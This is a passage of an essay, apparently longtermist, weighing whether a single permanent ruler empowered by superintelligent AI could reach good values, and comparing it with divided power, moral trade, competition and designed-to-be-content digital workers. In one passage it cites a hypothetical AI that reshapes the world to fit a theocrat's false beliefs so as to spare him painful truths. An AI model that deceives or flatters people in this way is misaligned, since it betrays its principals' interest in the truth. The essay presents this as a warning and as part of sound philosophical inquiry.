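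In a simple model, a ruler spends *c* on herself and *g* on doing good, and she maximizes ln *c* + *εg*, where *ε* is a small number that measures how much she cares about doing good. She spends on herself until another unit is worth no more to her than a unit given away. That happens when 1/*c* = *ε*, so she keeps 1/*ε* units for herself however rich she becomes. If *ε* is one-millionth, she keeps a million units, so out of a fortune of a trillion she gives away all but one part in a million.

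The behaviour of today's richest people doesn't fit this very well. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. If they earn a real return of 5% a year, they could spend $800 billion annually without touching their capital, but they give away about $50 billion, roughly 6% of that income. Within rich countries, wealthier people may even give a smaller share than others.

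This is weak evidence, as the two authors recognize. Some billionaires put off most of their giving until late in life, so one year's donations may understate what they will give in total. Billionaires are also nowhere near owning a galaxy. In the model, a person whose fortune is below 1/*ε* gives nothing, so low giving today is compatible with enormous generosity later. But the richest people so far provide little evidence that such generosity would follow.

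A more serious weakness of the model is that *g* needn't stand for anything good. The model shows only that a very rich person will spend most of her money on whichever desire is slowest to be satisfied. She might want endless blissful copies of herself, a collection of galaxies, or more and more shrines to her own image. If *g* stands for the doctrine's temples, then by the same calculation a very rich ruler who is only mildly devout would spend all but a millionth of her fortune on them, just as a mildly altruistic one would on doing good.

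MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider whether altruists might gradually come to own most of the world without converting anybody. People who care about the distant future tend to save more, which increases their wealth over time, and they may also choose to have more children. But people with bad goals can also be patient, and the process takes time. It could hardly work at all under ideological lock-in, because one regime already controls everything and can stop anyone else from catching up.

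### Rulers with a creed

In some ways a purely selfish ruler would be less worrying than a devout one. David Althaus and co-authors suggest in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that most people would be content with a galaxy or two if they considered only their own comfort. Moral desires take far more to satisfy, because a person who believes the whole universe ought to honour her god has a reason to care about every star in it.

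If a selfish ruler kept one galaxy and let other people settle the remaining 20 billion or so, the loss on a linear view would be trivial. But she might leave the other galaxies empty, out of indifference or fear of future rivals, and nearly all the value would then be lost even though she had no ideology. Unlike a devout ruler, though, she would have no objection in principle to other people using what she didn't need. Altruists could also bargain with her more easily, as Althaus notes in the comments on *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*.

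An ideology can also prevent the reflection that the optimistic case requires. Althaus thinks the most central feature of fanatical ideologies may be that they forbid criticism and treat doubters as evil. A ruler who sincerely believed such a doctrine would regard open-ended inquiry as a temptation to sin and might be proud of resisting it. A greedy ruler has no comparable reason to stop her adviser from thinking about ethics, though she may ignore its conclusions.

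Some writers on AI have hoped to avoid this problem by having machines serve people's idealized preferences instead of their present ones. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished they were. Althaus and co-authors point out that a fanatic may wish to be more devout and unwavering, in which case moving him closer to his ideal would make him more fanatical.

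They imagine the leader of a theocratic state who gains access to superintelligent AI in 2040, having already had thousands of people tortured and executed. If he learned the truth, he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies had been largely right. They suggest that an AI that really cared about his interests might spare him that pain by reshaping the world to match his beliefs.

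The example is a convincing warning about an AI that tries to please the actual man, but it is less convincing as an objection to idealized preferences, which depend on what he would want if he knew the truth, even if learning it would hurt him. If he is cruel because he falsely believes God commands it, a version of him who fully understood that the belief was false might have no reason left to be cruel. A doctrine that simply values the glory of one people above everything else may contain fewer factual claims that could prove false.

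In practice, though, the leader would probably decide how the machine idealizes his preferences. He could tell it to treat revelation as certain and work out everything else from there. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, said in a 2023 interview that Althaus quotes that he saw no reason to think a head of state with very bad values would become nice after becoming rich, powerful or superhuman. He added that some people will deliberately build AI to promote their religion rather than to help them question it.

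People who aren't fanatics can also be reluctant to revise their beliefs. Althaus and co-authors cite surveys in which about 20% of people in Western societies don't think their beliefs should depend on evidence, and about 30% of Americans say they would side with their religion if it conflicted with science. These answers are a poor guide to what people would do after a thousand years with a brilliant and patient teacher, but they do suggest that a ruler picked at random might not want such a teacher.

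Not every ideological ruler is a fanatic. Althaus and co-authors mention a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi views without absolute certainty and so could still change his mind, and they believe that many real fanatics can reform. Deng's China had an official ideology and still changed course. Whether a doctrine improves may therefore depend more on how certain the ruler is than on how repellent the doctrine is at the start.

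### Whether it matters who reflects

Some people think human beings are so alike that almost anybody would reach good values on reflection. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, comes close to this view in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He expects that a small group may have to use powerful AI to prevent a catastrophe, and he wants them to do it without fixing their own moral opinions, or any nation's, in place. To show why, he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed theirs. But he also thinks that if the group did the job properly, it shouldn't matter who they were. In a footnote, he guesses that acting on his own idealized preferences would lead to the same future, or very nearly the same, as acting on those of all humanity.

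Soares's main reason is that his idealized self would probably choose to let humanity decide. That may well be true, since he already values fairness and other people's freedom to shape their future, but it is weak evidence about a ruler who doesn't value these things. The reflective dictator in his version also gives up power, so this case doesn't support the idea that one person could go on ruling the universe and do it well.

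Soares adds that people who could build a safe superintelligence would have shown unusual competence and good sense, which he thinks go together with a willingness to hand over power. A state that stole the technology, or seized it from its builders, wouldn't have shown those qualities. Althaus and co-authors worry about the opposite selection effect, because fanatics seem more willing than others to take power by force.

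In the comments on *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, a defender of Soares argues that human brains are very similar and that people's moral views have converged even as their lives have become less like those of their distant ancestors. The commenter thinks Catholicism wouldn't survive reflection, because it is false and believers have to avoid certain simple true thoughts. On this view, people will agree about high-stakes questions, such as whether slavery is wrong. They may still disagree about chocolate and vanilla ice cream, but each can have the flavour they like.

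A critic in the same discussion replies that reflection could lead almost anyone to many different end points, and that there is no neutral way to extrapolate someone's values, so whoever chooses the method will influence the result. The defender regards the number of arbitrary choices as an open empirical question, which seems fair, since nobody has carried out this kind of reflection.

The ice cream example is less reassuring than it looks. On a linear view, one of the most important questions about the future is which experiences should fill billions of galaxies. The answer may be a matter of taste, like the choice between chocolate and vanilla, but it would matter far more than most questions people now regard as moral. Letting everyone choose for themselves would solve much of the problem, but a regime with one official doctrine is unlikely to allow it.

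In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks Yudkowsky why differences between people's values wouldn't also ruin the future if a small error in an AI's values would. Some of Carlsmith's friends sincerely approve of the endless repetition and simulated happiness that Yudkowsky considers ruinous errors.

Carlsmith borrows an image from Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track through the middle of the network and then split, ending up on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, but with unlimited power they might build entirely different worlds. Even closely related views can split this way. A classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing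 suffering, might prefer it empty.

Carlsmith calls the idea that humans' values would converge a "thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He still thinks a great many humans with unlimited power would do much better than a paperclip maximizer, and he is wary of judging anyone by what they would do with the whole universe. Checks and balances have always let people live together without needing to find out.

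In the LessWrong comment thread *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, readers argued over how selfish people are. One thought that most people care about each other for its own sake and that society would collapse if they didn't. Another thought that the world runs mainly on self-interest and pointed to how little the average person gives to charity. Both were describing people who live under laws and need others to trust them. A permanent world ruler would have neither constraint, so everyday behaviour may be a poor guide to how one would act.

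### Agreement so far

Optimists can also point out that nearly everyone already values health, wealth and some control over their own lives. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that these things are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree about them while wanting quite different lives. They add that humanity has hardly begun to reflect, so views that are close now could still end up far apart, just as two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

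Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, facing intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of the practice. A world state would have no outside power to pressure it into changing its doctrine.

Past moral progress is similarly limited as evidence that a ruling power would come to better values. Slavery has lost its defenders, and even dictatorships now pretend to be democracies. But we judge the past by the values that won, so history naturally seems to have moved towards them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several explanations for the spread of liberal values that give no reason to expect further progress under a world state. These values may have spread because the countries that held them happened to industrialize first, because the values suited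 economies that relied on educated workers, or because countries that wanted trade and peace had to get along. If AI did the work and only one country remained, the last two causes would disappear.

Moral progress has also depended heavily on wronged people protesting for themselves. Chickens can't protest, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. The example regime could design its digital workers never to complain, and even to enjoy serving.

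### How much optimism is left

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three possibilities. In the first, hardly anyone with different starting values would converge, even under good conditions. In the second, humans would converge with one another, but not with aliens or AIs. In the third, the best moral arguments are so strong that a good share of humans, aliens and AIs would come to accept them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse now find it less plausible than they once did that only humans would converge on better values. Many people assume this, and it would make almost any human dictator safer than a misaligned AI. But if only a narrow range of futures is very good, shared human nature isn't precise enough to lead everyone there, and anything strong enough to do so would probably work on other minds too. Their argument is weaker on an easygoing view, where people need to agree only roughly, because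 human nature might be enough for that.

If people's values never converge, each person seems to have a reason to seize as much power as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply with the example of someone who has a billionth of the world's power and spends a lifetime increasing it a hundredfold. By that person's standards, the future improves by less than a millionth of the value it would have if they held all the power. They could probably do more good by assuming that broad convergence is possible, because the future is worth far more in that case. This reply works for private individuals, but much less well for a government that already has a tenth of the world's power and could imagine taking the rest. If that government believed no one else would ever come to share its values, the reply would give it little reason to hold back.

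In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% when he first came across some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, and settled on 5–10% after studying them more closely. These are one philosopher's judgements about the future in general, not about a future under a dictatorship. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people with power would converge on the right values and act on them. They are more hopeful about a future where only some people do and can bargain with everyone else, but under a single permanent ruler those people would have very little to bargain with.

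## What several centres of power add: discovery and trade

A future in which many people hold power could turn out well even if most of them never developed good values. People who live in different ways may discover things that a single ruler would miss. People who disagree can also bargain, and a minority with good values may then get most of what it wants. Both arguments are about results, so they would hold even if freedom had no value in itself.

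### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of the argument from discovery in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that because people make mistakes and usually see only part of the truth, they should be free to try "different experiments of living", as long as they don't harm others. Everyone else can then see how the experiments turn out.

Mill admitted that few people's experiments would improve on established practice, but that is a reason to want many of them. If one new way of life in a thousand is an improvement, a society that tries only ten probably won't find one. Mill opposed letting a gifted ruler choose for everyone instead, partly because he thought the power to compel others corrupts whoever holds it.

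Mill's main evidence was Europe, which he believed had kept improving because its nations and classes had followed such different paths. Each would gladly have forced the others onto its own path, but such attempts rarely succeeded for long, and in time each adopted good things the others had found. He contrasted Europe with China, which he believed had stood still for thousands of years after making its people alike. His account of China was poor history, and Europe's success has many possible causes. Still, a permanent world regime would end the situation he described, because one rival would have forced everyone onto its path.

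MacAskill took up Mill's idea in *What We Owe the Future* and called it political experimentalism. According to Reason's review, *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he wants free speech so that better ideas can spread, and fairly free migration so that people can leave bad societies for better ones. He also likes charter cities, which run under their own laws. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) writes that in such a "morally exploratory world", people's free choices would lead the best societies to win out over time. He compares it to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", where communities pursue their own ideals, anyone may leave, and nobody may impose an ideal on others.

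A single state can run experiments too. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) criticizes MacAskill's book for mentioning only one political experiment with approval, Deng Xiaoping's charter cities, and for passing over the massacre in Tiananmen Square. Deng's one-party government still learned a good deal by letting some cities follow different rules. The example regime could likewise give a thousand planets different laws and learn which ones led to more food, less crime or greater devotion to the doctrine. But it couldn't learn whether devotion was worth having, because its officials would judge every result by the doctrine. Under Mill's arrangement, the people living the experiment judge it for themselves, and others can copy it without permission.

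People's free choice of where to live is also an imperfect test of how good a society is. People migrate for things such as safety, wealth and pleasant company. Migration doesn't reflect the interests of animals, of digital workers whose owners won't let them leave, or of people who would exist only if a society decided to create them. A society with splendid lives for its citizens and miserable ones for its digital workers might attract more people than any other. Debate has a similar weakness. MacAskill wants societies to organize discussion so that better arguments win, but Wei Dai, a commenter on the essay, replies that people strongly disagree about which arguments are better.

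### One ruler or a hundred

An invented example helps show the value of discovery. Suppose each holder of power has a 5% chance of reaching the right moral view and acting on it, and that those who fail do nothing good or bad by that view. Readers who doubt that there are moral facts can take "right" to mean close to their own idealized preferences.

A single ruler has a 5% chance of getting it right. If a hundred equally powerful holders of power each have an independent 5% chance, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.4%.

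The value of that success depends on how much one holder can do with a hundredth of the resources, or about 200 million reachable galaxies. On a bounded view with a low ceiling, that is far more than enough to reach the ceiling, and dividing power raises the expected score from about 0.05 to nearly 1.

If value is proportional to the resources put to good use, dividing power makes no difference on average. A single ruler has a 5% chance of putting all the resources to good use. If a hundred holders each control 1% of the resources, about five succeed, so the expected share put to good use is still 5%. But dividing power makes it nearly certain that a small part is put to good use.

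The hundred holders might not be independent, though, since they may have had the same schooling or all consult the same AI adviser. Suppose they form ten blocs of ten, and everyone in a bloc reaches the same conclusion. The chance that at least one bloc is right is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Alternatively, the right view might be so strange that nobody would find it. If there is a 50% chance of that, and otherwise each holder has an independent 10% chance of finding it, then each still has a 5% chance overall. But the chance that at least one holder finds it can't exceed 50%, however many holders there are.

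| Who holds power | Chance that at least one is right | Expected share of resources used well |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 5% | 5% |
| 100 independent holders | 99.4% | 5% |
| 100 holders in ten like-minded blocs | 40% | 5% |
| 100 holders, with an even chance that the right view is out of reach | 50% | 5% |
| 100 holders who all reach the same conclusion | 5% | 5% |

Dividing power among a hundred governments would therefore do little for discovery if they all got their moral advice from the same AI system.

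These figures also depend on a lone ruler being no more likely to be right than anyone else. If she had a 20% chance of being right, perhaps because no rivals were hurrying her, she would be the better option on the linear view, by 20% to 5%. On the view with a low ceiling, the hundred independent holders would still be better, by 99.4% to 20%.

In the example so far, nobody learns from anybody else. If the holders who were right could persuade a fifth of the rest, the expected share with a hundred independent holders would rise from 5% to about 24%. A lone ruler has no neighbours to learn from. But mistaken views can spread too, so on a linear view discovery helps only if good moral ideas spread more easily than bad ones. Wei Dai's objection gives a reason to doubt that they do.

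### How people trade with those they disagree with

Trade could also increase the share without anyone changing their mind. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he stops eating meat. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth the small sacrifice of giving up meat, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

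Even direct opponents can gain from trade. If one person plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against it, the donations would largely cancel out, so both people might prefer to send the combined $2,000 to Oxfam.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik applies this reasoning to a struggle for control of the whole future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if it means eliminating most habitats. In his example, each side has a 50% chance of seizing control with the help of advanced AI. If each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the expected value of fighting is 50 for each.

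They could instead agree to keep some of every species but remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't need. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this deal at 60. The deal is better for both sides than the fight because each gives up what it cares about least.

The gains from trade could be enormous when people want different parts of the universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people have fairly ordinary ideals that the Milky Way alone could satisfy, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as many happy lives as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and leaves every other galaxy to the utilitarians, it gets nearly everything it wanted, and the utilitarians give up about one part in 20 billion.

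Trade can improve the result for a linear view in the example of the hundred holders. Suppose five are right and fifty of the others care only about the Milky Way. Those fifty would trade their distant galaxies for more of it. The remaining fifty, including the five who are right, would then divide the distant galaxies among themselves, and the share put to good use would rise from 5% to 10%. If all 95 of the others cared only about the Milky Way, that share would rise to nearly 100%.

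MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists are roughly ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general, so trade might greatly increase altruists' share of resources. But altruists disagree with one another, and many other people may also want distant galaxies once they are very rich or have reflected for a long time.

Some groups can get nearly everything they want from the same resources without dividing them. Forethought calls these groups' views "resource-compatible". For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

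The treatment of digital workers might be another such case. Suppose all hundred holders run economies like the example regime's, in which 99% of the population are digital workers with neutral lives. Five holders care about the workers, and giving a workforce very good lives would take 1% of its owner's output. The five could improve their own workforces and compensate the other 95 for doing the same. The compensation would total 95% of one holder's output, which is less than a fifth of the five holders' combined output. Nearly all the workers would then have good lives, even though 95 holders still didn't care about them.

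Moral trade is rare today. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge tried to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before anyone could trade, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law. Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. If one person agrees to stop eating meat as part of a trade, the other has to believe that he has really stopped and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Someone might start eating meat in the hope that others would pay him to give it up.

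MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts and find deals that people would have missed. Those abilities would help check whether Paul eats meat, but it is less clear that they would reveal what he would have done without the deal.

### When trade fails

Trade helps people least when they want to use the same resources in incompatible ways. If two groups hold linear views and each wants every galaxy for its own precise purpose, a compromise may give neither much more than it could achieve with its own share. Having similar values can make trade even less useful. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob may each gain more from a deal with Claudia than with each other, because no act of worship would satisfy them both.

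Some people would prefer fighting to compromise. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If *M* is the total amount of matter, a brain made from half of it would have a value of (*M*/2)², or *M*²/4, while a 50% chance of using all of it has an expected value of *M*²/2. He thinks such people are rare. But anyone who expected an extra reward for total victory would also see a bargain as a loss, and this might include a movement that believes its god must rule everywhere.

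Sacred values complicate trade in a different way. Tomasik reports that offering people money to give up something sacred seems to make them less willing to compromise, though they may give it up in return for something else they hold sacred. A devout state might refuse to sell one of its holy sites at any price, but agree to spare a rival faith's shrines if the rival protected the state's shrines in return.

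Majorities can also prevent trade by banning what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this danger to today's bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs. If a democratic world government banned an experience worth more than all the others, no minority could buy it at any price. Pluralism therefore needs both elections and limits on what a majority may forbid.

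The best time to trade is hard to judge. People may accept a modest share of the universe now but demand far more once they are very rich and only their limitless desires remain unsatisfied. Tomasik also thinks it would be easiest to divide space before anyone sets out to settle it. One round of talks could take 110 million years in a civilization that filled the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across. But people who trade early may give away galaxies they would have valued after more reflection.

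Under a single permanent ruler, the main problem is that nobody else has anything to offer. As Tomasik says, bargains reflect power, however unfair that seems. A subject of the example regime who cared about the digital workers would have no galaxies to trade and, since machines do the work, no labour the state needed. The state also forbids her to argue for them in public. Redesigning the workers might reduce the state's output by only 1%, but she couldn't make up even that loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that when only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the right values to begin with.

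A ruler could produce some of the same benefits by choice. If she weren't sure which moral view was right, she could give the Milky Way to one ideal and the other galaxies to another. In Ord's smaller example, Alex wants to fly from Boston to Paris but worries about the climate. Alex flies and pays to offset twice the carbon, which is better for both Alex's enjoyment and the climate than staying home. A ruler certain of one official doctrine would see no reason to compromise like this.

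### What a single authority could prevent

Divided power also has costs that unified control might avoid. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming could support more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming.

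Competition between digital minds could cause such changes much faster, because the minds could easily copy and modify themselves. Minds that cared only about work might displace those that also enjoyed friendship or play. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds lose consciousness altogether because it doesn't help them compete. In space, groups that used every star to settle more stars might outgrow groups that used some of them to live well.

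Assadi thinks it is hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future, one shaped by competition, without a world government, strong cooperation between separate powers, or a defensive advantage large enough for groups to ignore their rivals. To estimate the chance of such a future, he suggests multiplying the chances that each of the three will be missing, given that the ones before it are missing too. If each of these chances is a half, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 1/8. He leaves open how good or bad that future would be, since the present world is also largely the product of competition and contains much that is good.

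Threats are a further danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people with good values would be less willing to make such threats and so might lose most of what they own.

Carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value. Suppose rival powers spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, and a given amount of resources can create a hundred times as much bad as good. Even if everyone put the other 99% to its best possible use, the total on a linear view would be 0.99 − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction. On bounded views that count good and bad separately, Forethought's essay also concludes that carried-out threats would probably prevent a mostly great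 future. A ruler with no rivals would have little to gain from making such threats, and nobody could use them to extort anything from her.

A common authority could deal with both dangers without an official ideology. It could forbid conquest, punish anyone who threatened to create suffering, and limit how fast groups copied themselves or claimed new stars. Communities could still worship, argue and experiment as they liked within those rules. Separate powers can sometimes keep such rules without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered places and moving along one place each day, and they enforced the system themselves. Governments later agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These cases are encouraging, though preventing an arms race across many galaxies would be much harder.

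An ideology could make cooperation easier, because people who share a goal have less reason to compete. Assadi points out that some followers of older creeds, from early Islam to Marxism-Leninism, wanted one state to rule everyone in the creed's name, so a new creed might bring about a world government where treaties could not. But to prevent races and threats, people need to agree only on some rules of conduct. If a state imposed agreement on everything else, it would lose the variety that makes discovery and trade possible.

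Even a limited authority couldn't be neutral about values, because it would have to decide which beings its rules protected. If it excluded digital minds, a ban on torture wouldn't protect them. It might also grow into the tyranny it was supposed to prevent. Assadi warns that moving towards world government increases that risk and suggests that cooperation between separate powers may be more promising. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

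Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill as saying that if some lasting settlement is unavoidable, we should prefer values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". A permanent authority that protected inquiry and the right to leave would fit that description, but the example regime would not. The regime looks better if the only alternative is uncontrolled competition. On views that value only conscious lives, if that competition ended with minds that felt nothing, the future would be worth about as much as extinction, whereas the regime would at least have its prosperous human subjects.

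## How well people would live, and what freedom is worth in itself

The example assumes that the regime's subjects are prosperous, but a real regime with permanent control might or might not let its people live well. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) asks what life would be like if the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) used superintelligent AI to gain control of humanity's future. He tentatively expects the average subject to live fairly well, though he also expects such a future to miss most of the value it could have had. He takes a broadly utilitarian view, and warns that this future looks considerably worse to anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake.

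### Comfort without leverage

OscarD argues that rulers need to rule harshly only if they are afraid of losing power. If everyone knew that AI had made rebellion hopeless, the government would have little to fear from a protest or a hostile article. It could use tiny drones to stop anybody who attempted serious violence, and it would have less reason to police what people thought.

OscarD himself points out that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control, even when firmly entrenched. This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because no past regime could be certain it was safe. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, but always with a hostile state across the border. The Soviet Union did relax its control after Stalin's death, when his successors released huge numbers of prisoners from labour camps.

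But a regime can also repress people out of conviction. If the example regime forbids people to question its values because it thinks such questions are wicked, it will still think so when it feels safe. Repression would also become very cheap. In 1989, East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. An AI system could do that job at almost no cost, so even a slight preference for obedience might keep the censorship going.

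OscarD also argues that the persecution of minorities, terrible as it is for Tibetans and Uyghurs today, would affect only a tiny share of all the people who ever live, because nearly everyone in a CCP-led future would probably be culturally Han Chinese. The state might have assimilated minorities by force, or excluded them when it settled space and created digital minds. This argument holds for groups that exist now, but a state that persecutes whoever differs from the majority can find new targets in every generation. If it consistently imprisons one person in a thousand for dissent, that share doesn't shrink as the population grows.

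Centrally planned economies have usually innovated more slowly than market economies. OscarD thinks superintelligent AI could let a planner handle information about as well as a market does, or at least well enough to avoid another Great Leap Forward. In that campaign, Mao forced industrialization and collective farming on China, and tens of millions of people starved. Local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, and the state took grain from the villages based on those reports. An AI system could have counted the grain, but Mao could still have ignored the count. When his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it.

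Great wealth would also let rulers make their subjects well off with a small share of output. Suppose the economy grew a millionfold and the population a thousandfold. If the rulers spent 1% of output on their subjects, each subject would have ten times today's average income.

The rulers would still have to want to spend the state's wealth on their people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states have served their people largely because they needed them. Governments relied on citizens to run the economy, pay taxes and fight wars, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators depended on police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does the work, brings in the revenue and provides the security, a ruler loses very little by neglecting the population.

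The closest existing example of a state that doesn't need its citizens is the rentier state, which depends on them less because it lives on oil or similar income. Qatar and Kuwait give their citizens free health care and well-paid public jobs, but little power over the government. Migrant workers, who make up most of the population in both countries, live much less well. Oil money lets a ruler be generous to the people whose loyalty he needs, but a ruler with an army of machines might not need anyone's loyalty.

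In Kulveit and colleagues' milder scenario, people lose their influence over the state but might stay rich and enjoy low crime and excellent public services. In the harsher one, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that an ideology that did people enough harm used to undermine itself, because it needed people to maintain it. If machines maintain it instead, it can do far more harm and survive.

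The two Koreas show how differently two governments can treat similar populations. In 1945, the Soviet Union and the United States divided a country with one language and a long shared history. Average incomes in the two halves were still roughly similar around 1970, but most estimates now put the South's at more than twenty times the North's. North Korea's government kept putting the army first during a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of its people, and the regime is still in power.

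Political freedom doesn't explain the whole difference. Much of South Korea's growth took place between 1961 and 1987, when the country was mostly under authoritarian rule. But its rulers needed skilled workers. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as places where autocrats had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped produce democracies after two generations. A regime that ran on AI could be as rich as South Korea without any such reason to look after its people.

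Surveys suggest that people in China are about as satisfied as people in some democracies. A commenter on OscarD's post quotes the World Happiness Report, in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. China scores 5.92, close to South Korea's 6.04, though well below Taiwan's 6.67. China ranked first in a 2023 Ipsos survey, but another commenter notes that Ipsos surveyed people only online and so missed many poor people. People who live under censorship may also answer cautiously. Even so, it would be hard to argue from these figures that life without political freedom is generally miserable.

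### Minds made to be content

Most of a permanent regime's subjects might not be human. Suppose the example regime redesigns its digital workers, who make up 99% of its population, so that they love the doctrine, enjoy their work and want nothing else. The main philosophical theories of what makes a life go well imply quite different conclusions about how well these workers live.

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The workers' lives could then be excellent if they really felt the happiness they expressed, but the state might not try hard to find out whether they did. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an emulated human brain whose developers have an incentive to prevent her from appearing to suffer, whether or not she does. Similarly, a worker's cheerful report is poor evidence of happiness if the state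 built her to give it.

Even real contentment may fall far short of the best feasible experience. A state that wants cooperative workers doesn't need to make them ecstatic. If contentment is worth a hundredth as much as the best experiences the same resources could support, a universe full of contented workers scores 0.01 on a linear view.

Desire-based theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. The workers seem to do perfectly by this standard, but only because the state gave them desires that it was going to satisfy anyway. A mind whose only wish was for the doctrine to remain in force would have everything it wanted without doing or enjoying anything. Some versions count only idealized preferences, but a mind built never to waver might have the same preferences even when they are idealized. Other philosophers think that creating a desire and satisfying it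 adds nothing good to the world, much as there is no point in giving someone an itch so that you can scratch it. On that view, the workers' satisfaction would have no value.

An objective-list theory holds that certain things, often including knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. The workers might be highly skilled and devoted to their friends, so they could have many of these things. If the doctrine were false, though, they would be wrong about something central to their lives, and it's doubtful that they would have autonomy.

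Philosophers have already debated this about AI servants. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), defends designing robots that want to serve human ends. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* recounts his later thought experiment about a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes a person to any specification at the press of a button. He thinks it is permissible to use the machine to make people who want above all to serve us.

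Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, disagrees. He imagines servants who are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy serving, are never asked to do anything immoral, and are free to leave. He thinks even these servants lack full autonomy. Everything they want depends on what somebody else wants, and they have their desires only because those desires suited their creator.

Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele to show why the origin of a desire matters. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is less industrious but thriving in her own way, until the dean hypnotizes her into becoming Ann's psychological twin. Ann then seems to be running her own life, but Beth doesn't. On Mele's account, it matters whether someone could get rid of desires that another person implanted. Humans can't easily shed the desire for food, but they have many other desires they can drop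 or change.

This makes autonomy a matter of degree. Loyal workers who also had many other interests, and could revise them, would have more autonomy than workers who loved only the doctrine. Bales thinks that even AIs built to want whatever is morally good would lack autonomy, because their makers would have created them as "mere hammers in the hands of morality". On this view, serving a doctrine instead of a master's whims would not be enough to make workers autonomous.

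Bales asks whether creating such beings is wrong, not how good a future full of them would be. But he calls autonomy a central good of a life well lived. If that is right, a willing servant's life is worth less than an equally happy life with more independence.

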